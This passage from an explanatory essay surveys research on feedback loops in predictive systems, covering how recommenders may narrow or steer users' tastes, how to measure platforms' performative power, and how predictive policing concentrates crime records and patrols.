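Viewing depends on last week's viewing, last week's recommendations and an outside shock, ξ. Recommendations depend on current viewing and on earlier recommendations. The aim is to find g, the effect of recommendations on viewing. Cheng and colleagues use "steerability of consumption" to mean the difference in average viewing caused by recommending one thing instead of another.

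Suppose two people watched the same amount of cryptocurrency video last week, but one of them had also watched a lot the week before, when a jump in the price of Bitcoin was in the news. A platform that adjusts its recommendations gradually will still show that person more cryptocurrency videos. If that person watches an hour more than the other this week, the model attributes the extra hour to the recommendations. The two similar viewers got different recommendations because the platform was still responding to the earlier news, even though it chose nothing at random.

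This is why the method needs shocks in two successive weeks. With a shock in only one week, last week's viewing and last week's recommendations would generally move together. If the platform had no memory, so that r was zero, recommendations would be a fixed function of last week's viewing, and the method would have the same problem as the property website.

The method also assumes that viewing two weeks ago affects viewing now only through last week's viewing and recommendations. A lasting interest in cryptocurrency would break this assumption, and the analyst would mistake the effect of that interest for the effect of recommendations. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding long-term habits to the recorded data, but the platform may have shaped those habits too. Steerability is a difference in averages, so it can be zero even if recommendations make viewing much more uniform.

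### What the confidence intervals cover

Even with a good estimate of how people respond, an analyst needs to know its margin of error. In 2025, Li and colleagues proved a central limit theorem that gives margins of error for a model's settings after a fixed number of rounds of retraining. They also give a range for the stable point, the settings at which retraining would change nothing. Gao, Wen and colleagues later extended this work to cover gradual updates as well as full refitting.

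Retraining carries errors forward. If chance makes this month's model too severe, it changes next month's data, which then affects the next model. For a model with a single setting, let V be the variance of its error, Σ the part due to the latest sample, and k the distance the retrained setting moves when the deployed one moves by one unit. Then

Vₜ₊₁ = k²Vₜ + Σ.

If Σ is constant, V settles at Σ/(1 − k²). When k is 0.57, the true variance is about 1.5 times Σ, and a nominal 95 per cent interval that accounts only for the latest sample should contain the right value about 89 per cent of the time. In a simulated lending market with this much feedback, it did so 88.8 per cent of the time.

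In that market, high interest rates drove away low-risk borrowers, which left the lender with a riskier pool to learn from. The next table shows how often nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the stable point in 10,000 runs.

| Method | Weak feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the model once | 82.0% | 4.4% |
| Retrain, counting only the latest sampling error | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Retrain, counting inherited error too | 95.2% | 96.6% |

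A lender that fitted its model once would have a valid confidence interval for the settings suited to its original customers. Under strong feedback, though, that interval would almost never contain the settings that retraining eventually reaches.

None of these intervals measures how much variance the forecasts removed. The property website, for example, always publishes the average price of a group of similar homes. After three rounds in which 30 per cent of prices changed to match the estimate each time, the standard deviation had fallen from $10,000 to $5,900, but the average had not changed. With 10,000 sales per round, the 95 per cent interval for the average would narrow from about ±$196 to ±$115. The interval would be correct in every round, but it would look more precise because the estimates had made prices more uniform.

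Unless the analyst already knows how the data respond to the model, the method also requires the operator to deploy slightly altered versions of the model and compare the results, for example by using different prices in different local markets. The theory assumes that people respond smoothly and weakly enough for retraining to converge.

### Measuring a platform from outside

Regulators and independent researchers usually can't see a platform's stored forecasts or alter its model. Hardt and colleagues proposed performative power as a measure they could still estimate. It is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause by taking some action open to it. If z(u) is what person u does now and z_f(u) what they would do if the firm took action f, then

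performative power = the maximum over f of the average of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)].

The investigator chooses the people, the behaviour, the distance and the set of actions. For a video platform, the distance might be the change in hours spent on a certain genre. The definition doesn't require deciding which companies compete in the same market, a common obstacle in competition cases. In a simple theoretical model, a monopoly had the most performative power, while two firms offering perfect substitutes could have none.

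The average is over the size of each person's change, so opposite changes do not cancel out. If a new ranking makes half the users watch two hours more and the other half two hours less, average viewing stays the same, but the average size of the change is two hours. No one can be observed under both rankings at once, so an experiment usually measures the difference in averages. That difference can't exceed the average size of the individual changes, and the firm may have stronger actions than the one tested, so the measured effect is a lower bound on performative power.

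In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured such a bound for web search without the search engines' help. Their browser extension, Powermeter, rearranged the results before the user saw them. For each search, it randomly kept the original order, swapped the top result with the second or third, or made other changes such as adding advertisements or shopping boxes. Over five months, more than 80 people made about 57,000 searches with it during their everyday browsing.

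On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 per cent on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than 50 per cent. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes to a lower position, clicks fell by an average of 66 per cent across searches where Google itself shows such items. The effect of position was larger for searches with many candidate results. It also seemed larger on Bing, but participants used Bing too little for a precise estimate.

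The researchers designed the experiment around the Google Shopping case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024. Google had demoted rival services, often by several places, while displaying its own in prominent boxes. The experiment used milder versions of both changes, so its results are a cautious estimate of how much traffic such changes can divert.

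The 57,000 searches came from about 80 people willing to install the extension, so they provide much less information about the public than the same number of searches by different people would. The random assignment still gives strong evidence that position affected these users' clicks. The experiment does not show that Google's forecasts became more accurate or that people's choices became more alike. A firm with high performative power could use it to make behaviour more varied. Steering requires the power to move clicks, but to show steering, an outsider also needs forecasts, outcomes and a record of model changes over time.

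In the European Union, the Digital Services Act provides a legal route to some of this information. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance. They can also require a company to explain how its recommender system works and how it tested the system. Vetted researchers can request internal data through a national regulator, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. The examples of such data in the rules include the results of companies' own A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a service.

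Researchers can use this access only to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them. Someone studying a loss of variety would have to connect it to a risk such as harm to media pluralism. The Act gives researchers no right to change what users see, so they still depend on experiments the company chose to run, on natural variation in its records, or on volunteers with a browser extension. The Act does not cover hospital risk scores or police forecasting systems.

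## Recommender systems and the convergence of tastes

Social media algorithms are typically designed to maximise clicks. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm can get more clicks by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by just showing people what they already like, because it can then show them items they are likely to click on. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

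A system that maximises clicks gains from users becoming more predictable only when they develop strong, regular tastes for something it can supply. Suppose a page has room for one video, and a user is equally likely to want any of four genres on each visit. The service can get a click on at most 25 per cent of visits. If the user came to want cooking videos 90 per cent of the time, the service could get a click on 90 per cent of visits by always showing one. A user who never clicked on anything would also be perfectly predictable, but the service would gain nothing.

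Zach Freitas-Groff, in the blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that existing systems do. Because making people more predictable is hard, he expected any benefit from doing so to be lost in noise and to be smaller than the benefit of better matching their present tastes. He also distinguished changing people's preferences from giving them information. If a service introduces someone to a new channel, their later clicks may become easier to predict even though they want the same things as before.

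The news simulation by Krueger and colleagues cannot settle this. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell himself co-wrote, noted that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. Carroll and colleagues expect the incentive to be most direct in systems trained to maximise long-term engagement, which companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on.

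### Three kinds of narrowing

Recommendations could narrow each person's range, make people more alike, or concentrate consumption on fewer items. These changes need not happen together. The change from the first row of this table to the second is an example from *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), with four users and four items, A to D. The other rows show two more possibilities.

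| What the four users consume | Items per user | Average overlap between users | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A; B; C; D | 1 | 0% | 0.25 |
| AB; AB; AB; AB | 2 | 100% | 0.50 |
| ABCD; ABCD; ABCD; ABCD | 4 | 100% | 0.25 |
| A; A; B; B | 1 | 33% | 0.50 |

Overlap here is the number of items that both users consume, divided by the number that at least one of them consumes. Concentration is the sum of the squares of each item's share of total consumption. From the first row to the second, each user's range doubles, but the users become identical and nobody consumes two of the items any more. In the third row, the users are also identical, but total consumption is no more concentrated than in the first row.

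*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) separates variety within each user's consumption from variety between users, and argues that recommendations can affect both. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) cites evidence that people who don't follow recommendations also narrow the range of what they consume, and that recommendations can widen it. In the paper's own model, recommendations make users more alike.

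Russell's claim is mainly about how regular each person's behaviour is. As with the cooking and football fans earlier, a service that knows its users well gains from this regularity, not from users being similar to each other. Much of the research on recommenders measures similarity or concentration, which is only indirect evidence of whether people have become more predictable.

### Simulated shoppers and listeners

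Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated two years of shopping, starting from the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers. They retrained the recommender every simulated month on the latest purchases. They also varied the share of choices in which people follow the recommendations (the adoption rate) from zero to 100 per cent.

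The effect on similarity depended on the algorithm. With LightGCN, which learns from the network of who bought what, average overlap between users was up to 110 per cent higher than when nobody followed the recommendations. At full adoption, it recommended only the 20 most popular products. With NeuMF, a neural network, overlap fell by up to 33 per cent. NeuMF was also the most accurate of the algorithms tested, so accurate predictions did not require users to be similar.

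Overlap can double when everyone receives the same short list. Suppose two customers have each bought 30 kinds of product, 10 of them in common. Their overlap is 10 out of the 50 kinds they have bought between them, or 20 per cent. If both then buy the same 20 new kinds, it rises to 30 out of 70, or 43 per cent.

A second study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), compared eight algorithms on Amazon purchases and listening records from the music site Last.fm.

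| | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,021 | 366 |
| Items | 1,448 products | 9,254 artists |
| Largest rise in overlap, from no adoption to full adoption | More than doubled | About 15% |
| Algorithms with the largest rise | SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 | DCN-V2 |

The researchers attribute the difference to Last.fm's larger and more fragmented selection, where listeners had less in common to begin with. Their measure of overlap may also have contributed, because it counts whether two people have both played an artist but not how often. In the Last.fm simulations, the most popular music gained plays mainly from people who already listened to it. Listeners could therefore spend more of their time on the same hits without raising the measured overlap.

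The Amazon results suggest that recommending only a small share of the products is a warning sign. When the researchers first tested the algorithms, the three that later more than doubled overlap recommended between 2 and 7 per cent of the products, while the other five recommended between 39 and 71 per cent. A company could check this share before launch, although eight algorithms are too few to establish a general rule. The name of the algorithm is a less reliable guide, since SpectralCF and BPR raised overlap only moderately in the 2025 simulations, which also used Amazon data.

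Both studies found that each simulated user's consumption was generally more varied at high adoption rates, while total demand on Amazon usually became more concentrated. In the 2025 study, individual variety increased among medium and heavy buyers but hardly changed among the lightest buyers. The studies measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when a person has bought every item in their history equally often and approaches 1 when one item dominates. Someone who buys coffee 50 times and nothing else has a coefficient of zero, the score for perfect variety. Someone who buys coffee 40 times and ten other products once each has a coefficient of 0.71. A lower coefficient can therefore mean that people divide their purchases more evenly among the same few products, without discovering new ones.

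The 2026 study also tracked the coefficient over time and found that individual variety fell at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in variety from recommendations is illusory. However, variety fell even at an adoption rate of zero, when simulated users ignored the recommender. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing different adoption rates at the same point in time, and recommendations still generally increased variety on this measure when compared that way.

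### How the simulated users choose

These results depend on assumptions about what people do when they ignore recommendations. In both studies by Barlacchi and colleagues, such users choose from a set of candidates, of which 40 per cent are popular overall, 40 per cent are items they have chosen before, and 20 per cent are new to them. Apart from random noise, an item's appeal depends on its overall popularity, with a bonus for rare items. Personal taste affects the choice mainly because the candidates include past choices. The researchers acknowledge that their model of shoppers leaves out prices, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty.

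The adoption rate also stays fixed throughout each run, so simulated users follow a recommender that shows everyone the same 20 products as often as they follow one that suits them. Real users might start to ignore the uniform recommender, which would limit the convergence.

Other models assume that recommendations change tastes. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025) simulates users with confirmation bias, who tend to approve of items that match their tastes and reject those that don't. A user's tastes move towards each item they approve of and away from each item they reject. In simulations that started from data on 7,375 users of the review site Ciao, recommendations became less varied over time while measured accuracy rose. Stronger confirmation bias increased both effects. Users also formed clusters, growing more like their nearest neighbours as the overall population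 became more polarised.

Russell's claim predicts this pattern, but the pattern follows largely from the model's design. The recommender always has direct access to each user's current tastes, so its accuracy rises because those tastes become stronger and more concentrated, not because it learns more about them. The simulation shows what would follow if people reacted to recommendations in this way, but it doesn't test whether they do. The loss of variety was also partly avoidable. On the Ciao data, re-ranking the recommendations to favour different categories raised their variety by 15 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

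### Podcasts on Spotify

Field experiments avoid assumptions about how people choose. In April and May 2019, Spotify tested personalised podcast recommendations on 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten suggestions. A neural network chose the treatment group's suggestions using each person's music history and demographic details. The control group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country.

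Holtz and colleagues found that personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9 per cent but narrowed each listener's range. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the entropy of each person's listening across categories was 11.5 per cent lower in the treatment group. Personalisation also made listeners less alike, increasing the differences between them by 6 per cent.

The listeners behind the 11.5 per cent figure were not strictly comparable across the two groups, because more people in the treatment group tried a podcast. When the researchers estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either group, they again found a fall. Podcasts can also have several category tags, so a person who plays a single podcast may appear to have varied tastes. The personalised suggestions may have had fewer tags, which could explain some of the fall, but the researchers couldn't tell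 how much.

Some of the effect appeared in parts of the app that the experiment had not changed, such as search and saved items. There, the treatment group streamed 10.5 per cent more podcasts, and each listener's entropy was 3.3 per cent lower. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may affect preferences. But people who discovered a podcast on the home page might have used search to find the next episode. As Freitas-Groff's distinction implies, they may have gained information without changing what they like.

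Holtz and colleagues cite a trial with different results, a 2019 experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left individual variety unchanged or raised it, but reduced variety across all users. They also cite an observational study of Spotify in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety causes people to stay, a company that cares about long-term revenue has a reason not to narrow its users' tastes.

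### A frozen recommender at Netflix

In a more recent trial, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the treatment group received each improvement as Netflix released it. The researchers all worked for Netflix.

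The improvements made viewing less concentrated. The sum of squared shares fell by 5.7 per cent for recommended titles and by 1.2 per cent for the titles people played. Viewing moved from the most popular 5 per cent of titles to moderately popular ones, while viewing of the least popular half hardly changed. Subscribers watched for 0.37 per cent longer, and the number of distinct titles they played rose by 1.2 per cent.

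The researchers suggest this happens because a recommender falls back on hits when it can't predict what someone would prefer. Suppose 60 per cent of subscribers would most enjoy a hit and 40 per cent would most enjoy some less popular title. If the recommender correctly identifies half of the second group and shows the hit to everyone else, 80 per cent of subscribers see it. If it learns to identify three-quarters of them, 70 per cent do. On this account, predicting people's tastes more accurately reduces concentration, which fits the result for NeuMF in the shopping simulation.

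The trial is good evidence that better recommendations don't always concentrate demand, but it is weaker evidence about Russell's claim. Both groups received personalised recommendations, so the trial measures the effect of about two months of improvements rather than of having a recommender at all. Concentration could also fall across all subscribers while each person's habits became more regular.

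### A sleep reminder that increased viewing

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) followed users after a change to their recommendations ended. In 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform ran a one-week campaign in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of these videos for randomly chosen users until each user had received one. The researchers analysed 100,000 users each from the treatment and control groups.

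About 18 per cent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The treatment group used the app 14.8 per cent more late at night instead of going to bed. Eight weeks after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher.

Luo and colleagues argue that the reminders gave the recommender new information. Some users responded well to celebrity videos that it had rarely shown them, and it then adjusted what it recommended. To separate the recommender's behaviour from the users', they write

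videos played = videos recommended × conversion rate,

where the conversion rate is the share of recommended videos that people actually watch. The same split applies to each category's share of viewing. The table uses their figures for the eight weeks after the campaign. The last column shows the change in viewing that exposure does not account for.

| Category | Change in share of recommendations | Change in share of videos played | Change not due to exposure |
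|---|---|---|---|
| Games | +3.9% | +4.3% | +0.4% |
| Celebrity entertainment | +0.6% | +1.0% | +0.4% |
| Books | −2.4% | −2.4% | 0.0% |
| Technology | −0.2% | −1.6% | −1.3% |

For games and books, nearly all of the change in viewing matches a change in the platform's recommendations. An analyst who saw only what people watched might conclude that viewers had developed a taste for games and lost interest in books. For technology, most of the change came from how people responded to recommendations. This does not establish a change in taste either, because the platform may have chosen less suitable technology videos.

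Across all categories, recommendations rose most for content that celebrity fans already tended to see. Conversion rates rose in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the recommender learned, not that the reminders advertised celebrities. But recommendations of gaming videos rose far more than those of celebrity videos. The treatment group also used the app more at night, and if people watch more gaming videos then, this alone could have produced some of the shift.

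The researchers describe the effects as unusually large for a campaign that changed at most about one in 400 of a user's daily recommendations. The true effects may be larger still, because the platform trains its recommender on everyone's data, so some of the change may have spread to the control group. The trial shows that temporary changes to recommendations can have lasting effects on behaviour, but it cannot show how much people's tastes changed, because the recommender was still running and had adapted to them.

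### Comparing a recommender with a safe baseline

Carroll and colleagues propose estimating a recommender's effect on preferences before deployment. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect records of the lists that users saw and the items they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each user's current preferences from this history, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. The model learns by trying to predict the next choice.
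3. Simulate the new recommender. The model predicts what a user would choose from its first list, adds that choice to the user's history, updates the estimated preferences, and repeats the process.
4. Compare the resulting preferences with a baseline that the designers consider safe.

The comparison takes the value a user would place on the items they choose under the new recommender and subtracts the value they would place on those same items with their baseline preferences. A large gap means that people have come to enjoy things they would otherwise not have cared for. This is a reason to inspect the recommender more closely, though it does not prove harm.

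The researchers tested two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that picked items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. They also trained recommenders to do well by both baselines and by current preferences. The table shows total scores over ten steps in a simulation with access to the users' true preferences.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
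|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained on long-term engagement and both baselines | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained on long-term engagement scored highest when judged by its users' current preferences. However, the users' choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. Adding the baselines to the training target largely prevented this, but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

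In practice, nobody can observe true preferences, so a company would have to rely on a model learned from records. In the test, this model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the value of the harmful one. Measured by users' initial preferences, it put that value at 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08. The simulation also gave the recommender a strong incentive to steer users, because the researchers made users with certain preferences choose less randomly. It therefore shows that the method can detect steering but doesn't establish that real recommenders steer.

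### Choosing the baseline

The conclusion can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a listener values a typical jazz track at 0.2. After a year with a new recommender, the listener plays a lot of jazz and values it at 0.8.

| Baseline | Value of jazz under the baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Random recommendations from a catalogue with a lot of jazz | 0.7 | 0.1 |
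| Random recommendations from a catalogue with little jazz | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The listener's taste has changed by the same amount in every row, but the change looks natural only against the second baseline. Using initial preferences as the baseline makes any change in taste suspect, including a child outgrowing cartoons. The previous recommender may also have shaped those preferences. If it had already narrowed people's tastes, this baseline would favour keeping them narrow and penalise a new recommender that broadened them again.

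A random recommender avoids some of these problems but depends on the catalogue. If most available videos are sensational, random recommendations will mostly show people sensational videos, and a drift towards them will count as natural. The baseline is also unrealistic, because few people would keep using a service that showed them random items from a catalogue of millions. Carroll and colleagues present both baselines as crude first proposals and expect them to flag some harmless recommenders.

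The measure can also miss problems. If a recommender reduced a listener's enjoyment of pop from 0.6 to 0.3 while continuing to play it, the gap would be −0.3, which looks better than no change. A loss of variety alone doesn't affect the measure either. Suppose a viewer enjoys cooking and football videos equally, and the recommender fills the page with cooking. The viewer's choices become much more uniform, but the gap is zero because the viewer values cooking as much as before.

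With a holdout group, researchers can observe a baseline instead of simulating one. The members' tastes develop in the real world, where they are affected by the same changes in age, fashion and circumstances as everyone else's.

### Separating taste from exposure

A person who watches more cooking videos may have come to prefer them or may just be seeing more of them. Researchers can distinguish the two by offering the same choices to people who have used the recommender and people in a holdout group. They would need a washout period, in which both groups see the same neutral page and the recommender no longer responds to either group.

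Suppose everyone initially chooses cooking and football equally often from a neutral page. The recommender then fills its users' pages with cooking until 90 per cent of their clicks are on cooking. The table shows three possible results when those users return to the neutral page.

| What the recommender changed | Cooking clicks with the recommender | Cooking clicks on the neutral page | Variance on the neutral page |
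|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure only | 90% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Exposure and taste | 90% | 75% | 0.19 |
| Taste only | 90% | 90% | 0.09 |

With the recommender, the variance of each user's clicks fell from 0.25 to 0.09. About two-fifths of that fall persisted on the neutral page (second row). Researchers should calculate each user's variance before averaging, because opposite changes in different users would cancel out in a comparison of average clicks.

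A washout requires more than ending the intervention. After the sleep campaign, the platform's recommender kept using what it had learned, so the two groups continued to see different videos. A neutral page removes that difference, but people may still remember channels they discovered earlier. Researchers could test for a change in taste rather than knowledge by offering both groups videos from creators neither group has seen.

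Another test is to look at what people choose outside the platform. If users of the recommender also borrow more cookery books or watch more cooking on other services, seeing more cooking on the recommender's page cannot directly explain the increase. Spotify's figures for search and saved items are a partial version of this test, because people can also use those parts of the app to return to podcasts they found through the recommendations. Data from other services would usually require volunteers, who may not be typical. Friends in the two groups may also influence each other.

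Neither test shows by itself that people have become more predictable. To test this, researchers would compare forecast errors in the two groups during the washout period. A model trained only on users of the recommender would predict them better for that reason alone, so each group needs its own model, trained on the same number of people and clicks. If the error is still lower for people who used the recommender, their behaviour has become more regular. If the difference disappears on the neutral page, the recommender had made clicks easier to predict only by controlling what people saw. The comparison should include people who stopped using the service, since their departure could also lower the error.

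The experiment would have to last long enough for tastes to change, which may take many months. Netflix already runs trials with a frozen recommender, but its 2025 trial lasted 60 days, and Aridor and colleagues report measures of viewing and ratings, not forecast error. A frozen recommender also still personalises recommendations, so a comparison with it would show only the effect of later improvements. Measuring the full effect on people's tastes would require a group that had received no personalised recommendations from the start.

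## Predictive policing and the narrowing of crime records

A crime record reflects both where crimes happen and where someone noticed and recorded them, just as a viewing record reflects both what people like and what the page offered them. If a police department sends more patrols to one district because of a forecast, officers there will record more drug dealing and dangerous driving, even if neither has increased. The records become more concentrated in that district, and the forecast seems to have been right.

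Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime and patrols are the only source of records. If patrols divide their time equally, the next recorded crime is equally likely to come from either district, and a correct forecast has an expected squared error of 0.25. If 90 per cent of patrols go to district A, 90 per cent of recorded crimes will come from A. A correct forecast now gives A a 90 per cent chance of producing the next record, and its expected squared error falls to 0.09. The score has improved because the records have narrowed, even though crime is still evenly split between the districts.

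Patrols may also deter crime, so they can affect how much crime occurs as well as which crimes are recorded. A department that looks only at its own records can easily confuse these two effects.

### Earthquakes and patrols

PredPol, one of the first companies to sell crime forecasts to American police, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. The software divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and forecasts the crime rate in each one as

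λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the box's long-run rate and the tᵢ are the times of earlier recorded crimes. Each new record raises the forecast by θω at once, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. In total, one record adds θ expected crimes to the forecast.

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out where the comparison with earthquakes fails. Seismographs detect earthquakes wherever they happen, whereas police officers are limited in number and the forecast determines where they go.

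The danger of narrowing depends on who supplies the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police. A forecast directly affects only the discovered incidents.

### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues describe the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends its one officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The first few days might go like this:

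| Day | Chance of a patrol in A | Officer goes to | Crime discovered? | Records afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | Yes | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 67% | A | No | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 67% | A | Yes | 3, 1 |
| 4 | 75% | B | Yes | 3, 2 |
| 5 | 60% | A | Yes | 4, 2 |

By day six, A has a 67 per cent chance of a patrol, although the table contains no evidence that A has more crime than B. The officer visited A four times and B once.

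If the two districts have equal crime rates, the share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a random value. This value follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the districts' initial numbers of records. If each district starts with one record, every split is equally likely, so there is a 20 per cent chance that one district will end up with more than 90 per cent of the patrols.

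A longer history makes the final split of patrols less random but no more accurate. If two equally troubled districts start with 609 and 379 records, the first will almost certainly end up with between 58 and 65 per cent of the patrols. New records never show that the districts are the same, because they arrive in proportion to the old ones.

When the rates differ, the district with more crime eventually receives all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a patrol that discovers a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 52.4 per cent of them to B, but in the urn model B's long-run share is 100 per cent.

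Starting from ten records each, B's share takes about 37 years to rise from 50 to 60 per cent on the average path. Over that time, early luck matters far more than the real difference between the districts.

The process is much faster when the rates are higher and further apart and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each record a 1 per cent chance of deletion each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols were going to the first district, although it had only 56.7 per cent of the incidents. When records expire, patrols can also end up in one district even if both have equal rates, because once a district's last record has expired, no patrol goes there to create another.

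### Weighting discoveries by the chance of a patrol

The correction gives less weight to discoveries in areas that are patrolled more often. After each discovery, the department draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two colours differ. If 90 per cent of the balls are red, it keeps 10 per cent of the discoveries in A and 90 per cent of those in B.

Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and discovers crimes on 10 per cent of the days in A and 11 per cent of those in B. The raw record shows 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. After the correction, an average of 9 and 9.9 remain, which matches the true ratio of 10 to 11. Dividing each count by the area's share of patrols, as in inverse propensity weighting, gives 100 and 110 without discarding any records.

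The correction removes the bias but can't restore the missing information. B could easily have had eight or fourteen discoveries instead of eleven, which would have made the weighted figure 80 or 140 rather than 110.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's published algorithm by filtering the records before they reached it. They ran each one-year simulation 300 times. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right allocation. With the filter, they still fluctuated noisily, but around the right allocation.

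### Adding residents' reports

Residents can report crimes in a district that no officer visited that day, so new crimes can still be added to its record. The next table shows the long-run share of patrols in the busier district, calculated from Ensign and colleagues' formula. The calculation assumes that residents report crimes in proportion to how often they happen.

| Weight given to residents' reports | Rates of 10% and 11% | 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day | 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day |
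|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 62.4% | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 53.6% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| 100% (the correct share) | 52.4% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Even a small weight on reports stops the runaway feedback, and weighting reports and discoveries equally leaves an error of one to five percentage points. As Ensign and colleagues emphasise, reports alone don't remove the error, but they greatly reduce it. A system that learns from burglary reports is much less exposed to this problem than one that learns from drug arrests. The department can remove the remaining error by applying the correction to the discoveries and leaving the reports at full weight.

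### Drug records in Oakland

In the best-known study of this loop, from 2016, Kristian Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crimes and compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and census data (Isaac 2018, *Human in the Loop*). Drug use appeared to be spread across the city, but the police records clustered in West Oakland and Fruitvale, two mostly non-white, low-income areas. The algorithm would have sent patrols to much the same places and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

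In this part of the study, the forecast reproduced a record that was already narrow. To examine the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac added a 20 per cent chance of discovering extra crimes in the targeted places. The algorithm became increasingly confident that crime was concentrated there. The result shows how the algorithm would respond to extra discoveries, but not how many extra crimes real patrols would discover, because Lum and Isaac assumed the increase.

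Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home and that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum and Isaac replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that about 65 per cent of the incidents involved possession, and that they chose drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison. They added that the feedback result doesn't depend on the map of drug users. However, The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use any forecasts PredPol had issued to police.

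### A simulated year in Baltimore

Ten years after the Oakland study, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, asked whether older methods of directing patrols cause the same problem. They simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore from 1 January 2019 and compared three algorithms:

- PredPol's aftershock model, which gives recent crimes more weight.
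- A density map based on at least a year of records. It places a smooth bump over each past crime and adds the bumps together.
- The same kind of map based on only the last month, which is closest to traditional hot-spot policing.

Each algorithm ran 20 times in each of eight settings. The settings combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and records from patrols alone or from patrols and residents. Residents reported each crime with a probability of 40 per cent. When k officers were in a neighbourhood, they detected each crime there with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ. The simulation then added the detected and reported crimes to the records, which it used to place the next day's patrols.

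Semsar and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly officers were spread across neighbourhoods.

| | PredPol | One-year map | One-month map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings where its patrols were the most evenly spread on average | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Settings where its patrols became more concentrated | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

PredPol's patrols were usually the most evenly spread over the 300 days, but they became more concentrated in every setting, usually at the fastest rate. A longer simulation might therefore have reversed the ranking. The one-year map usually changed most slowly, probably because its older records diluted the new ones.

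Accuracy in this study means the share of all crimes, including those missing from the simulated records, that patrols detected. PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight settings, but by the last day the one-year map was the most accurate in six. PredPol's accuracy fell over time in five settings, and the one-month map's fell in six.

The detection formula helps explain why accuracy tended to fall as concentration rose. The first officer in a neighbourhood detects half its crimes, the second adds 25 percentage points and the third only 12.5, so crowding officers together wastes their time. A department that scored its forecasts only against its own records could miss this loss, because those records would leave out undetected crimes.

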